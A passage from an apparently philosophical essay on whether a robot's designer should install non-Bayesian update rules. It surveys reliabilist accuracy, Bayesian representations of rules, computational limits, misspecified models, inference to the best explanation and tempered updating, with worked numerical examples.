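So far the designer has used their own credences to judge rules, and those credences could be wrong. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, judges rules by how they would actually perform. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it tends to be true across situations relevantly like the believer's own. Beddor extends this idea to credences, scoring their reliability by averaging their accuracy over a set of relevantly similar worlds, which he calls a domain.

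For example, suppose the domain contains one rainy world and one sunny world. Beddor measures accuracy as 1 minus the squared error. A credence of 0.9 in rain scores 0.99 in the rainy world and 0.19 in the sunny one, for an average of 0.59. A credence of 0.2 averages 0.66. The best credence is 0.5, which scores 0.75 in both worlds. In general, the most reliable credence in a proposition is the fraction of worlds in the domain where it is true, so the most reliable prior gives every world the same probability.

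Beddor can then reuse Greaves and Wallace's theorem. An update rule's average accuracy across a domain of N worlds equals its expected accuracy for an agent that gives each of those worlds probability 1/N. Such an agent would expect conditionalizing its own prior to be the most accurate rule. So the most reliable rule for the domain, among those that respond the same way to the same evidence, is to conditionalize the most reliable prior. This holds whether or not the agent actually has that prior. The result assumes the theorem's usual conditions, that the agent learns only truths and can't miss its evidence.

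Beddor's main illustration is someone who looks out of a window to see whether it's raining. In 90% of the similar worlds where they look and it appears to be raining, it is, so the most reliable response to that appearance is a credence of 0.9. Suppose they slightly overestimate their eyesight, so that conditionalizing on their prior would give 0.91. If they follow the reliable rule and adopt 0.9 instead, they depart from Bayesian updating on their own prior, but this lowers their expected Brier penalty by only 0.0001.

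Ira is at the other extreme. His prior is counterinductive, so the more green emeralds he sees, the less confident he becomes that the next one will be green. He is coherent, and he expects conditionalizing to be his most reliable option. But in a world like ours, he would do far better to respond to emeralds as someone with an inductive prior would. Suppose that after a long run of green emeralds, his own prior gives a probability of 0.2 that the next one is green, while the best prior would give 0.95. Conditionalizing then adds 0.5625 to his average squared error, more than five thousand times the increase in the rain example.

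Ira is a more extreme version of Pruss's robot. If his designer couldn't change his prior but could give him a rule that produced inductive credences, the designer would have good reason to install it. The rule would look like bad reasoning to Ira. It would also be a Bayesian rule for someone with a different prior, which raises the question of why the designer wouldn't give Ira that prior instead.

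Beddor's result also limits what a designer can claim for an incoherent rule. The most reliable credences for any domain are coherent, so holding "heads and unicorns" at 0.05 while "unicorns" stays at 0.1 could never be the ideal response. But Beddor suggests that an agent can fall short of the ideal and still be justified, because its update process is reliable enough if it is the most reliable one the agent can use. Conditionalizing takes a lot of computation, so a robot with limited memory might meet this standard with an incoherent heuristic if it can't manage anything better.

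A prior's reliability also depends on the domain in which we test it. Beddor imagines a demon who arranges Ira's world, and all the nearby ones, so that unobserved green emeralds become rarer whenever Ira observes one. In those worlds, Ira's counterinductive prior is accurate. Beddor leaves open whether this makes Ira justified, or whether we should test his prior in normal conditions, where there are no demons. Some philosophers define normal conditions as those in which an agent's belief-forming faculties can fulfil their function. That definition suits a robot well, because its designer has usually decided where it is supposed to work.

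A rule that suits one environment may do harm in another. If someone moves the unicorn robot to a place where 20% of the similar worlds with heads contain unicorns, it will score an average of 12.5 points lower with the built-in rule than it would by conditionalizing. The rule can also do harm in its original environment if the designer's estimate was wrong. A designer who puts the chance of unicorns at 1% expects the robot to score 6.5 points higher with the rule per toss that lands heads, but if the true proportion is 10%, it will score 2.5 points lower.

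### Judging the robot's prior from outside

If the robot and its designer disagree about which rule is more accurate, we have to decide whose probabilities to use when we evaluate the robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) face the same question about AI agents in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, where they want to define when an agent's performance is catastrophic and not merely disappointing. Their definition uses expected values, so they need a probability distribution over possible environments and designer preferences.

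Researchers often use an agent's own prior, the distribution its designer equips it with, to evaluate it. Marklund and his co-authors object that this prior is a component of the algorithm. The designer chose it and it helps determine what the agent does, so it is part of what we are trying to evaluate. They use the designer's uncertainty instead, and allow that a third party's beliefs could also be used.

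Their argument is about how well an agent acts, but it applies equally to how accurate its credences are. The robot calculates that conditionalizing will cost 90.09 and the built-in rule 92.59, but this calculation assumes the robot's own credence of 0.1 in unicorns. If that credence is itself under inspection, the calculation can't show that the robot is well designed. A designer with credence 0.01 would get a different answer, and so might an outside inspector. An inspector with credence 0.09 would agree with the robot and think the designer had made it worse.

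Marklund and colleagues also separate two reasons why a designer might be uncertain. One is empirical uncertainty, where the designer lacks information about the environment. The other, which they call specification uncertainty, arises when the designer knows everything relevant but hasn't yet written it down. For example, someone who could describe an environment in Python, given enough time, is at first unsure which program would be the correct description.

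Pruss's argument requires only that the designer know more than the robot, but to benefit from knowing more, the designer must also turn that knowledge into a rule that works as intended. Suppose the designer knows that there are no unicorns, but programs the robot never to change its credence in a conjunction when it learns that one half is true. The rule also covers "heads and the floor is wet". If the robot has a well-founded credence of 0.4 that the floor is wet, and the floor has nothing to do with the coin, its credence in that conjunction should rise from 0.2 to 0.4 after heads. The rule keeps it at 0.2. If this conjunction also has a weight of 1000, the designer should expect to lose 40 points from the mistake, more than five times what the rule gains on unicorns.

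## Whether the designers' knowledge could go into the prior instead

A designer who doubts that unicorns exist doesn't seem to need a special update rule, because they could give the robot a lower prior for unicorns and let it conditionalize. This is the strongest objection to building a non-Bayesian robot, and it succeeds in the unicorn example.

Suppose the designer has credence 0.01 in unicorns and thinks the coin has nothing to do with them. If the robot starts with the same credence, conditionalizing on heads leaves it with 0.01 for both "unicorns exist" and "heads and unicorns". The designer expects this robot to have a penalty of 9.91 after heads, compared with 11.52 for the robot with the built-in rule and 18.02 for the original conditionalizer.

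Greaves and Wallace's theorem implies that no other rule does better than updating from the new prior, judged by the designer's own probabilities. The new prior also keeps the robot coherent, unlike the built-in rule.

A commenter called William made a version of this objection under Pruss's post. He suggested a prior of zero for unicorns, so that the conjunction would stay at zero after heads. Pruss replied that his own prior for unicorns is not zero. That is a fair answer from someone describing their own beliefs, but a robot's designer gets to choose the prior. (Zero would be a poor choice, though. Conditionalization never raises a credence from zero, so no evidence could convince the robot that unicorns exist. A designer with credence 0.01 should also expect it to cost 0.1 points more than a prior of 0.01.)

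Pruss's argument depends on the designer knowing more than they tell the robot, and the objection is that they could put the rest of that knowledge into the robot's prior. So anyone defending a non-Bayesian rule has to explain why the designer can't pass the knowledge on, or why the robot couldn't use it.

### Rules that are Bayesian in disguise

Some rules that look non-Bayesian are really conditionalization from a different prior. For example, the repaired, coherent version of the built-in rule gives the robot credence 1 in heads and 0.05005 in unicorns after heads. If the robot conditionalizes as usual after tails, its credence in unicorns stays at 0.1.

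Suppose a second robot starts with credence 0.5 in heads, and its credence in unicorns is 0.05005 given heads and 0.1 given tails. It gets the same results as the first robot by conditionalizing. Its prior credence in unicorns is about 0.075, and it treats heads as evidence against them. The same construction works for any rule that always gives coherent credences and makes the robot certain of its evidence, as long as the possible pieces of evidence form a partition. A designer who wants such a rule can therefore install a prior instead.

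The original robot still has a prior of 0.1, but its rule might be a Bayesian response to some kind of message. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) give a test for this in *Inertial Updating with General Information*. They say that a rule has a Bayesian representation if we can assign each message a probability in each possible state of the world so that Bayes' rule takes the agent from its prior to the posteriors the rule prescribes. For a finite set of messages and a prior that rules no state out, such probabilities exist exactly when the prior is a weighted average of the posteriors, with every weight positive.

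One direction is familiar. A Bayesian's prior always equals the average of its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely it is to reach each one. For the other direction, suppose we have found suitable weights. We can then set

P(message | state) = weight of message × posterior of state / prior of state

For each state, these probabilities add up to 1 across the messages, because the weighted posteriors add up to the prior. Bayes' rule then gives back the original posteriors. If the weights are also the agent's own probabilities for the messages, the agent satisfies the martingale condition, meaning that its present credence equals the average of the credences it expects to have after the evidence.

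The repaired rule fails the test. The robot's credence in unicorns is 0.1 now, and it will be 0.05005 after heads or 0.1 after tails. Any average of those two later credences that gives heads a positive weight is below 0.1. The rule for the double-headed coin also fails, because the robot's credence stays at 0.1 after heads and drops to 0 after tails.

But the test becomes very easy to pass when the robot could receive other messages too. Dominiak and colleagues consider an agent that, for every event, might receive a message saying that the event has happened. If such a message never lowers the agent's credence in a state inside the event, and always lowers its credence in every state outside it, then the agent's rule has a Bayesian representation, however it responds to other kinds of messages.

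Adding one message to the unicorn example shows how this happens. The message is "the coin landed heads and unicorns exist", and it makes the robot certain of both. The repaired rule now passes, with weights of about 0.474 on plain "heads", 0.5 on "tails" and 0.026 on the new message. The robot behaves as if someone would tell it about the unicorns in 53% of the cases where the coin lands heads and unicorns exist. When it hears only "heads", it therefore treats the silence about unicorns as evidence against them. The designers may never have had this assumption in mind when they wrote the rule, and it may be false.

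An easier question is whether a single change of credence could come from conditioning. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, allow the conditioning to happen in a larger space, with propositions the agent doesn't have. They prove that an agent can get from P to P* in this way exactly when there is some constant B, at least 1, such that

P*(w) ≤ B × P(w) for every world w

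Conditioning on E in the larger space can make a world at most 1/P(E) times as probable as it was, so the condition is necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, Diaconis and Zabell split the prior into two parts, P* with weight 1/B and the remainder. They then add a proposition that is true in the first part and false in the second, and conditioning on it gives P*.

With finitely many worlds, this excludes only changes that give credence to a world that had none. The repaired rule's response to heads therefore passes. The world with heads and no unicorns has the largest increase, from 0.45 to about 0.95, so B must be at least 2.11 and the extra proposition can have a probability of at most 0.474, which is also the weight on plain "heads" above. The response to heads fails only when we pair it with the response to tails.

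(With infinitely many worlds, the condition excludes more. For example, a robot can't get from a Poisson distribution over the number of faults in a machine to a geometric one by conditioning. Large numbers of faults are so much more probable under the geometric distribution that no constant B is big enough. It can always go the other way.)

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, extends Diaconis and Zabell's result from one posterior to a set of possible posteriors, and arrives at the same weighted-average condition as Dominiak and colleagues, except that weights may be zero. He thinks a rational response to new information must meet this condition, because otherwise nothing the agent could have learned would explain the change. But he doesn't think meeting it is enough, because the extra propositions may be mathematical artefacts.

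He illustrates this with posteriors that are badly wrong about themselves. In a robot version, the robot will end up in one of two belief states, and in either one it is 90% sure that it is in the other. If its prior is an average of the two states, its rule passes the test, even though the robot will always be confidently wrong about which state it is in.

The robot leaves less room for invented stories if it has a proposition for each message and always becomes certain of that message's proposition when the message arrives. The weight on each message must then equal the prior probability of its proposition, and the posteriors must be the ordinary conditional credences. In the unicorn example with only two messages, the robot has propositions for heads and tails, so it passes the test exactly when it conditionalizes.

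### Knowledge the designer can't put into words

A mechanic may hear that a pump is about to fail without being able to say what they are listening for. To pass this skill on to a maintenance robot through its prior, they need to say how likely each kind of sound is from a healthy pump and from a failing one, and they may have no idea.

Diaconis and Zabell describe someone listening to a recording of Shakespeare on the radio who knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud. The listener starts with credence 0.5 in each and, after hearing the voice, thinks it is probably Olivier. The listener's brain reached this judgement before the listener was aware of it. Diaconis and Zabell call the demand for a list of vocal features "a logician's parody of a complex psychological process".

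After hearing the recording, the listener could try to work out what credences they would have had beforehand, in a space detailed enough to describe the recording, and then conditionalize. Diaconis and Zabell point out that this saves no work in principle. If E is what the listener heard, the new credence in A is P(A and E)/P(E), so judging P(A and E) for each A is equivalent to judging the new credence directly. They also cite psychological research on how hard it is for people to set aside what they already know.

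The mechanic has an easier way to teach the robot. They can listen to a few thousand recordings and give a credence for each, and an engineer can fit a function from sounds to credences. This gives the robot an update rule without anyone writing down a prior. (Trained networks also absorb much of what we might call their prior from data.)

A rule that its designers never fully spelled out can still be Bayesian. Brian Skyrms imagined an automaton whose engineer sees its probabilities shift for no stated reason. In its machine language, the automaton is conditionalizing on propositions the engineer can't access. Huttegger notes that this is possible only if the shifts meet his weighted-average condition.

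The pump robot might work like this, and its designer can check whether the condition holds. If 4% of pumps fail within a week, the robot's credences should average about 4% over a representative set of recordings. An average of 9% would mean that the function overestimates the danger for at least some recordings, which the designer has no reason to want. So when knowledge is hard to articulate, the designer has a reason to specify posteriors directly, but not to prefer posteriors that no Bayesian could have.

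### The labour of writing a prior

Other knowledge is possible to write down but would take too long, which leaves the designer with what Marklund and colleagues call specification uncertainty.

Marklund and colleagues use an example, for another purpose, that shows how large the job can be. They model the computer game Minecraft as a grid of a billion cells, each holding one of 440 types of block. A Python program that makes every arrangement equally probable needs only 12 characters, apart from the standard opening and closing code. But this prior contains nothing the designer knows about cities or parks. Marklund and colleagues think a program favouring arrangements with cities or parks would very likely have to describe them, which would take far more than 12 characters.

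This problem doesn't show up in the unicorn example because the designer only had to change one number. A robot that reasons about twenty yes-or-no propositions has about a million possible worlds to consider, and a complete prior needs a probability for each. Assumptions about which propositions are independent can greatly reduce how many probabilities have to be specified, but someone has to make those assumptions and check them.

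However, a complete update rule is even longer than a prior. It has to list the robot's credences after every possible piece of evidence, whereas a designer who chooses conditionalization only has to write the prior, and the formula computes the later credences. A special rule saves work only if it has a short description, and short descriptions tend to cover cases the designer didn't think about. This is how a rule meant for unicorns gave the robot the wrong credence about a wet floor. If labour is the only concern, a rough prior is therefore usually better than a special rule.

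Putting the designers' knowledge into the prior is harder when the robot receives messages from a source that nobody can model. Suppose a medical robot has credence 0.5 that a patient won't improve, 0.3 that they will partly improve and 0.2 that they will recover completely. An opaque outside algorithm then reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. To conditionalize, the robot needs to know how likely this report was under each outcome. Dominiak and colleagues consider that unrealistic, since the robot would have to know every report the algorithm might make and how each depends on the patient's condition.

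One proposal is that the agent should treat the report as a constraint and adopt the credences closest to its prior that satisfy it. The result depends on how the agent measures closeness. With the measures described as Bayesian, the medical robot keeps the ratio between partial and complete improvement, and its credences become 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32, the same as under Jeffrey's rule. With ordinary squared distance, they become 0.2, 0.45 and 0.35.

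Jeffrey's rule can also save a lot of work. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of a doctor thinking about three future operations, which have eight possible sequences of success and failure. The doctor learns that another hospital has had 80 successes in 100. If the order of successes doesn't matter, the doctor only has to judge four new probabilities, one for each possible number of successes, and can use the rule to calculate the new probabilities of all eight sequences.

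A designer who can't model how messages arise needs a rule other than conditionalization. But that rule doesn't conflict with conditionalizing on the robot's evidence, because the robot lacks the probabilities it would need to conditionalize. Dominiak and colleagues show that when the agent does know how messages arise, each message can be written as a constraint for which their method, with a Bayesian measure of closeness, gives the usual Bayesian posterior.

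The designer still has to choose among the Bayesian measures, which can give different results for a report such as "complete recovery is at least twice as likely as partial improvement". Two robots with the same prior and the same report may therefore end up with different credences. The method also assumes that the report is true. If the designer doesn't fully trust the source, Dominiak and colleagues have a weighted version that moves the robot's credences only part of the way toward those the unweighted method would give.

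### The cost of computing the answer

Even with an excellent prior, the robot may not be able to calculate its posterior in time. Forty yes-or-no propositions give about 1.1 trillion worlds. A delivery robot that checked a billion of them a second would need 18 minutes to add up the probabilities, and it may have half a second to decide whether to brake. There are much faster methods when the propositions depend on one another in simple ways, but they don't always. Dominiak and colleagues also cite Liu's (2026) result that extracting the likelihoods a Bayesian needs can be computationally intractable, even for an agent that understands how its signals arise.

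Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard for this situation in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They argued that no real machine can achieve perfect rationality, and suggested judging the program instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine could run would do better, on average, in the environments the machine will face. One of their examples is an automated mail sorter, which has to process each letter before a deadline. A program that reads addresses slightly less accurately may be better if it finishes in time.

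By this standard, the delivery robot should perhaps brake whenever the floor ahead looks shiny, without calculating any probabilities. Bounded optimality requires only that the program get good results, whether or not it resembles Bayesian updating. The best program depends on the machine, so a different one may be best if the designer installs a faster processor.

The designer can also do some of the calculation in advance. They might use a large computer for a week to work out their own posterior for ten thousand common situations, then store the answers in the robot. If the robot's own prior is cruder, the stored credences won't match what it would get by conditionalizing that prior, but they are still Bayesian because they were calculated from the designer's prior.

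So the amount of computation exact conditionalization requires gives the designer a good reason to replace it, but usually only with an approximation, which isn't the kind of rule Pruss had in mind.

### A robot smaller than its world

The robot is also part of the world it is trying to model. A complete model of a warehouse would have to include the robot and the contents of its memory, and therefore the model itself. It would also have to include other computers, some with more memory than the robot. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this problem in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Bayesian theory usually assumes that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent much smaller than its environment generally can't meet this assumption, so its model is misspecified.

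Conditionalization can behave badly when the prior leaves out the true hypothesis. Suppose a robot considers only two hypotheses about the crates that arrive at its warehouse, that 60% are red or that 40% are. In fact, each crate has a 50% chance of being red. Every red crate multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and every other crate divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 crates, the number of red ones will typically differ from the number of others by about 100, which gives odds of around 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the hypotheses. The robot will be almost certain of it, though it is false. If the robot watches for long enough, it will become almost certain of the other one, and it will go on switching for ever.

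While the robot is nearly certain of one hypothesis, its credence that the next crate is red is about 0.6 or 0.4, and its expected Brier penalty is 0.26. A robot that ignored the crates and kept its credence in each hypothesis at 0.5 would predict 0.5 and have an expected penalty of 0.25. Conditionalization has made the first robot's predictions worse, and more computing time wouldn't help.

The designer can improve on this without knowing the true proportion. They could make the robot count each crate as one hundredth of a crate, which is a form of tempered updating. After a typical 10,000 crates, its prediction would be about 0.52 or 0.48, with a penalty of 0.2504. If 60% of crates really were red, the odds would still reach about 3,300 to 1 in favour of the right hypothesis.

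In this example, the designer should add a third hypothesis, that half the crates are red, as the "change the prior" objection suggests. But this works only if the designer can identify the missing hypothesis and the robot has room for it. A designer might know that the robot's model leaves out something important, such as how the warehouse's suppliers respond to the robot's behaviour, without having a better model to offer.

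This obstacle does favour a different rule, because the designer knows that all the robot's hypotheses are false. The robot's prior excludes that possibility, and reweighting the hypotheses can't represent it. Greaves and Wallace's theorem still holds for the robot's own expectations, but those expectations assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

### No prior can cover everything

Hilary Putnam argued in *"Degree of Confirmation" and Inductive Logic* (1963) that no computable method can learn every pattern a computer could generate. If he is right, a designer can't avoid these choices by giving a robot with plenty of memory a prior that covers all such patterns and leaving it to learn whichever one its environment follows.

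We can adapt his argument to a robot that watches a lamp. Every second the lamp turns red or green, and just beforehand the robot gives a credence that it will be red. The lamp's controller runs a copy of the robot's program to find this credence, then shows green if it is 0.5 or more and red if it is less. Since the robot's program is computable, the sequence of colours is too, and a universal learner would eventually learn to predict it. But the robot never gives the colour that appears a credence above 0.5, so its penalty is at least 0.25 every time.

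The designer could add this sequence to the robot's prior as another hypothesis. The new robot would do well with the old lamp, but a controller with a copy of the new robot's program would defeat it in the same way.

Ray Solomonoff and Leonid Levin combined a very broad class of hypotheses into a single prior that a computer can approximate ever more closely but can't calculate exactly. Putnam's argument doesn't apply to this prior directly, because no lamp controller could calculate its predictions either. But Tom Sterkenburg concluded in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2019) that using the prior to avoid Putnam's argument fails. If we relax what counts as a computable method to admit a learner that uses this prior, we also have to consider a wider range of patterns it might face, and a version of Putnam's construction works again.

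None of this favours a non-Bayesian rule, because the lamp defeats every computable rule, including Pruss's. But it does mean that a designer has to decide which patterns the robot will be good at learning, whether they express that decision in a prior or in some other rule.

Putnam also described a method that doesn't start with a complete list of hypotheses. People propose hypotheses over time, and the learner accepts one and keeps it until the evidence contradicts it, then moves on to another. If anyone proposes the correct hypothesis, the learner will eventually accept it and never give it up. In a comment on Pruss's post, IanS similarly observed that we usually have to come up with hypotheses as we go along.

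Conditionalization doesn't cover adding a new hypothesis. If an engineer uploads a new theory of why the crates arrive in the order they do, the robot has no earlier credence in the theory to update. The designer could have reserved a credence of 0.05 for "something nobody has thought of yet", but the robot couldn't have calculated how probable any particular sequence of crates was on that hypothesis. It needs a further rule for how much credence to give a new theory and which old hypotheses to take it from.

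## Tests of other update rules against Bayesian updating

Researchers have compared several other update rules with conditionalization, using simulated coins, regression problems and neural networks, and conditionalization has often done worse. The other rule may be better, but the Bayesian agent may also have started from a bad prior or a misspecified model, which a designer could fix without giving up conditionalization.

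### A bonus for the best explanation

People often believe a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. In 1989 Bas van Fraassen sketched an update rule based on this habit and rejected it, arguing that anyone who followed it would accept a set of bets that guaranteed a loss. Igor Douven later made the rule precise, and he has defended it since 2013 with computer simulations. The rule starts with the same products as conditionalization and adds a bonus before rescaling them:

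new credence in H = [P(E | H) × P(H) + bonus for H] / (sum of the same quantity over all hypotheses)

Only the hypothesis that best explains all the evidence so far gets a fixed bonus, c. If several hypotheses tie, they share it. If c is zero, the rule is conditionalization. In Douven's simulations, the best explanation of a series of tosses is the hypothesis that makes the series most probable.

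His robot-like reasoners consider eleven hypotheses about a coin: that its chance of heads is 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Each starts with credence 1/11. Suppose the coin lands heads and the bonus is 0.1. For the hypothesis that the coin always lands heads, the product is 1 × 1/11, or 0.091, and the products for all eleven hypotheses add up to 0.5. Conditionalization therefore gives it 0.091/0.5 = 0.18, while the bonus rule gives it 0.191/0.6 = 0.32. If the coin keeps landing heads, the gap widens:

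| Heads in a row | Credence that the coin always lands heads, by conditionalization | The same, with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

A conditionalizer needs 22 heads in a row to pass 0.9, and the bonus rule needs only eight.

Douven used this threshold to measure speed. For each coin, he simulated 1,000 series of 500 tosses and recorded when each rule first gave the true hypothesis a credence above 0.9. The most common time was earlier for the bonus rule for every coin. It was also earlier when he required the credence to stay above 0.9 for the rest of the series. Douven thinks a medical researcher would want a rule like this, because it could let them announce a new treatment before their Bayesian competitors.

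But the bonus rule also reaches 90% confidence sooner when it is wrong. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads starts with eight heads in a row 43% of the time, and each time the bonus rule becomes 90% sure that the coin can't land tails. Bayesian updating needs 22 heads in a row to become that sure, and the same coin starts that way only 10% of the time.

Pettigrew replied to Douven in 2021 with a rule that shows the problem with measuring speed alone. A reasoner following the rule keeps its beliefs unchanged through the first nine tosses. After the tenth, it becomes certain that the coin's chance of heads equals the proportion of heads so far, and it never changes its mind again. If the coin is fair, the reasoner finds the truth at the tenth toss or not at all, so the rule does very well on Douven's measure even though it leaves the reasoner certain of a falsehood about 75% of the time.

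Pettigrew adds that a good Bayesian would decide when to announce a result by weighing the benefits of being right against the harms of being wrong, rather than waiting for a credence of 0.9. If a correct announcement earns one point and a mistake loses one, they should announce as soon as their credence passes 0.5.

### Winning most of the time and losing on average

Douven also compared the two rules' accuracy by simulating 1,000 series of 1,000 tosses for each coin and calculating Brier scores after 100, 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 tosses. At every stage and for every coin, the bonus rule was more likely than conditionalization to have the better score. Yet conditionalization had the better expected score, as Douven acknowledges, because the bonus rule's losing margins were much larger than its winning ones.

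An update rule can be more accurate than conditionalization in most cases and still have a larger average error. Suppose the leading hypothesis is true in 80% of cases, and a conditionalizer gives it a probability of 0.8, while a reasoner who adds a bonus to the leading hypothesis gives it 0.9. When the hypothesis is true, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.01, so the second reasoner is more accurate four times out of five. When it is false, the errors are 0.64 and 0.81. The average squared error is 0.16 for the conditionalizer and 0.17 for the other reasoner.

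Douven argues that someone could reasonably care more about being the more accurate reasoner most of the time. Pettigrew compares this to giving patients a drug with three equally likely outcomes, two of them small benefits and the third a disastrous side effect. The drug helps in most cases, but that isn't a good enough reason to prescribe it.

The gain disappears when we average over the prior, if the prior matches how the coins were chosen. When we pick one of the eleven coins at random and toss it once, the average Brier penalty over the eleven hypotheses is 0.873 for conditionalization and 0.894 for the bonus rule. Greaves and Wallace's theorem guarantees that conditionalization has the lower average penalty here, whatever the size of the bonus and however many tosses we make.

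A different supply of coins can reverse the result. After one toss, the bonus rule does better on the two coins that always land the same way, with a penalty of 0.530 compared with 0.764 for conditionalizing, and worse on the other nine. If a factory makes equal numbers of those nine, the bonus rule has the lower average penalty once the two extreme coins make up more than a quarter of the factory's output. A designer who knew this about the factory would have a reason to prefer the bonus rule to conditionalizing on equal priors, but would do better still by raising the prior for the extreme coins and letting the robot conditionalize.

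Douven points out that a Bayesian with a suitable prior can imitate the bonus rule exactly. Pettigrew objects that this prior would be wrong about how chances work. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 2/3 or 1/3, and a robot gives each hypothesis credence 0.5. After the coin lands heads, conditionalization raises the robot's credence in the 2/3 hypothesis to 0.67, while the bonus rule with a bonus of 0.1 raises it to 0.72. A robot that treats heads and tails alike could reach 0.72 by conditionalizing only if it believed that a coin with a 2/3 chance of heads lands heads 72% of the time.

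### Learning from others and from uncertain evidence

The bonus rule did better in a later test with groups. In 2017 Douven and Sylvia Wenmackers simulated reasoners who each tossed their own copy of the same coin, updated, and then averaged their credences with those of others who held similar views. They repeated this cycle many times, trying eleven bonus sizes and eleven definitions of "similar". One combination of a positive bonus and a definition had a lower average Brier penalty than conditionalization did with any definition, except when the coin's chance of heads was 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1.

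Pettigrew replies that the "Bayesian" reasoners in this test are Bayesian in only one of their two steps. They conditionalize on their own tosses, but then they average their credences with other people's, whereas a Bayesian would conditionalize on those credences as evidence. Suppose again that the coin has either a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of heads, and that two robots have each seen one toss land heads. Both have credence 0.67 that the chance is 2/3, so averaging leaves them at 0.67. Between them they have seen two heads, which should take them to 0.8. A Bayesian robot can work this out by multiplying its own odds of 2 to 1 by the other robot's odds of 2 to 1.

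Robots with a bonus of 0.1 would each start at 0.72 and stay there after averaging. This is closer to 0.8 than 0.67 is, because the bonus makes up for some of the evidence that averaging discards. The simulation is therefore a reason for designers to add a bonus if their robots can only average, but fixing the averaging would be better.

Borut Trpin and Max Pellert extended the comparison to agents that are unsure which side the coin landed on. In *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, one agent used Jeffrey's rule and the other added an explanatory bonus to it. The agent with the bonus more often gave a high probability to the coin's actual bias. Like Douven's comparison, this one counts successes, so it doesn't show how badly each agent did when it failed.

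Douven has since defended explanatory rules by arguing that their bonus can be adjusted to suit the environment, whereas Bayes' rule has nothing to adjust. Bayesians can adjust the prior, though.

### Turning down the evidence

Tempered updating changes the weight of the evidence. The reasoner raises each likelihood to a power η (the Greek letter eta) before multiplying it by the prior:

new credence in H is proportional to P(E | H)^η × P(H)

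With η = 1 the rule is conditionalization, and with η = 0 the reasoner never learns. With η = 0.4, evidence that would normally favour one hypothesis by 1,000 to 1 favours it by only about 16 to 1. Statisticians also call η the learning rate.

The robot in the previous section that counted each crate as a hundredth of a crate was using conditionalization, but its model was so crude that any designer could see how to improve it. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) found that conditionalization can also fail with a standard statistical model whose flaw looks harmless.

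Their simplest example is to predict a number Y from a number X. The hypotheses are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, and each assumes that Y varies around the curve by the same amount at every X. The correct curve, a flat line at zero, is one of the hypotheses and has a substantial prior. But the variation isn't constant, because half the data points have a random X between −1 and 1 and a Y that varies around zero, while the other half lie exactly at X = 0, Y = 0.

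After 100 data points, about 50 of them the extra points at zero, Bayesian updating produced an average curve that had large wiggles and predicted badly. Tempered updating with a power of about 0.4 produced a nearly flat curve that predicted well. Bayesian updating also did well when Grünwald and van Ommen gave it only the points that varied, so the extra points had caused the bad predictions, even though they lie exactly on the correct line.

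They then ran larger tests, in which Y depended on four variables and the reasoner had up to 50 or 100 to choose from. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), a longer version of the paper, has the details:

- When the model was correct, conditionalization did extremely well, and adding more irrelevant variables made no difference. Tempered updating did slightly worse.
- When half the points were uninformative zeros, conditionalization predicted badly and was overconfident about how well it would predict. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data with 100 variables than with 50.
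- Tempered updating needed about twice as much data with the zeros as without them. This is what we should expect from a good method, since half of the points contained almost no information.

Changing the prior didn't help. Grünwald and van Ommen's results looked the same when they gave every number of variables the same prior probability, and were similar with several other priors for the variables' effects.

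### How a group of bad hypotheses can win

Conditionalization moves away from the best hypothesis as evidence comes in because a Bayesian predicts with a weighted average of its hypotheses, and that average can fit the data in a way that no single hypothesis can.

Many wiggly curves can pass close to zero at X = 0 and differ everywhere else. Averaging them gives a prediction with little spread at X = 0 and more elsewhere, which matches the data. The flat line can't do this because its predictions have the same spread everywhere. So the wiggly curves gain credence as a group, although each one describes the data badly. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression.

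Whether this counts as a failure depends on how we judge the robot's predictions. They are good under the logarithmic score but bad if we ask for a single best guess of Y and measure the squared error. Grünwald and van Ommen accept that conditionalization is fine for someone who cares only about the logarithmic score.

They also needed a way to choose the power. Choosing the one whose averaged predictions have the best logarithmic score tends to give a power near 1, because that score rewards hypercompression. Their method, SafeBayes, instead scores each hypothesis separately and averages the penalties. Suppose two equally weighted hypotheses gave the observed outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Their averaged prediction is 0.5, which has a penalty of 0.69. Scored separately, they have penalties of 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. SafeBayes tries powers from 1 down to 1/256 and keeps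 the one with the lowest total of these averaged penalties, so it favours powers that concentrate credence on hypotheses that predict well individually.

Is tempered updating just conditionalization from a different model? Grünwald and van Ommen show that, for small enough powers, it is. In this other model, each hypothesis H gives the data the probability

truth × (probability under H / probability under the best hypothesis)^η

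The ratio is 1 for the best hypothesis, so that hypothesis is now exactly true. The truth and the best hypothesis appear in every term of Bayes' rule and cancel out, leaving the tempered rule.

But a designer would already have to know the truth to write this model down. The update rule doesn't require this knowledge, because of the cancellation. The rule is therefore a better candidate for a useful non-Bayesian rule than the bonus for explanations, which a designer could replace with a better prior.

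A critic can reply that the designer should let the variation depend on X, which would work here if the designer thought of it. Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose their example to cause trouble, and their experiments suggest, but don't prove, that conditionalization would never recover with unlimited variables. However, they cite later work in which Rianne de Heide found real data sets on which SafeBayes did substantially better. In the supplementary material to the 2017 paper, Grünwald and van Ommen also say that misspecification can cause problems that SafeBayes can't handle.

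### Changing the penalty as well as the power

Some of those problems call for a different way of measuring how well a hypothesis fits the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a way of understanding conditionalization that makes room for this. Suppose an agent must choose new credences q and wants to keep two quantities small:

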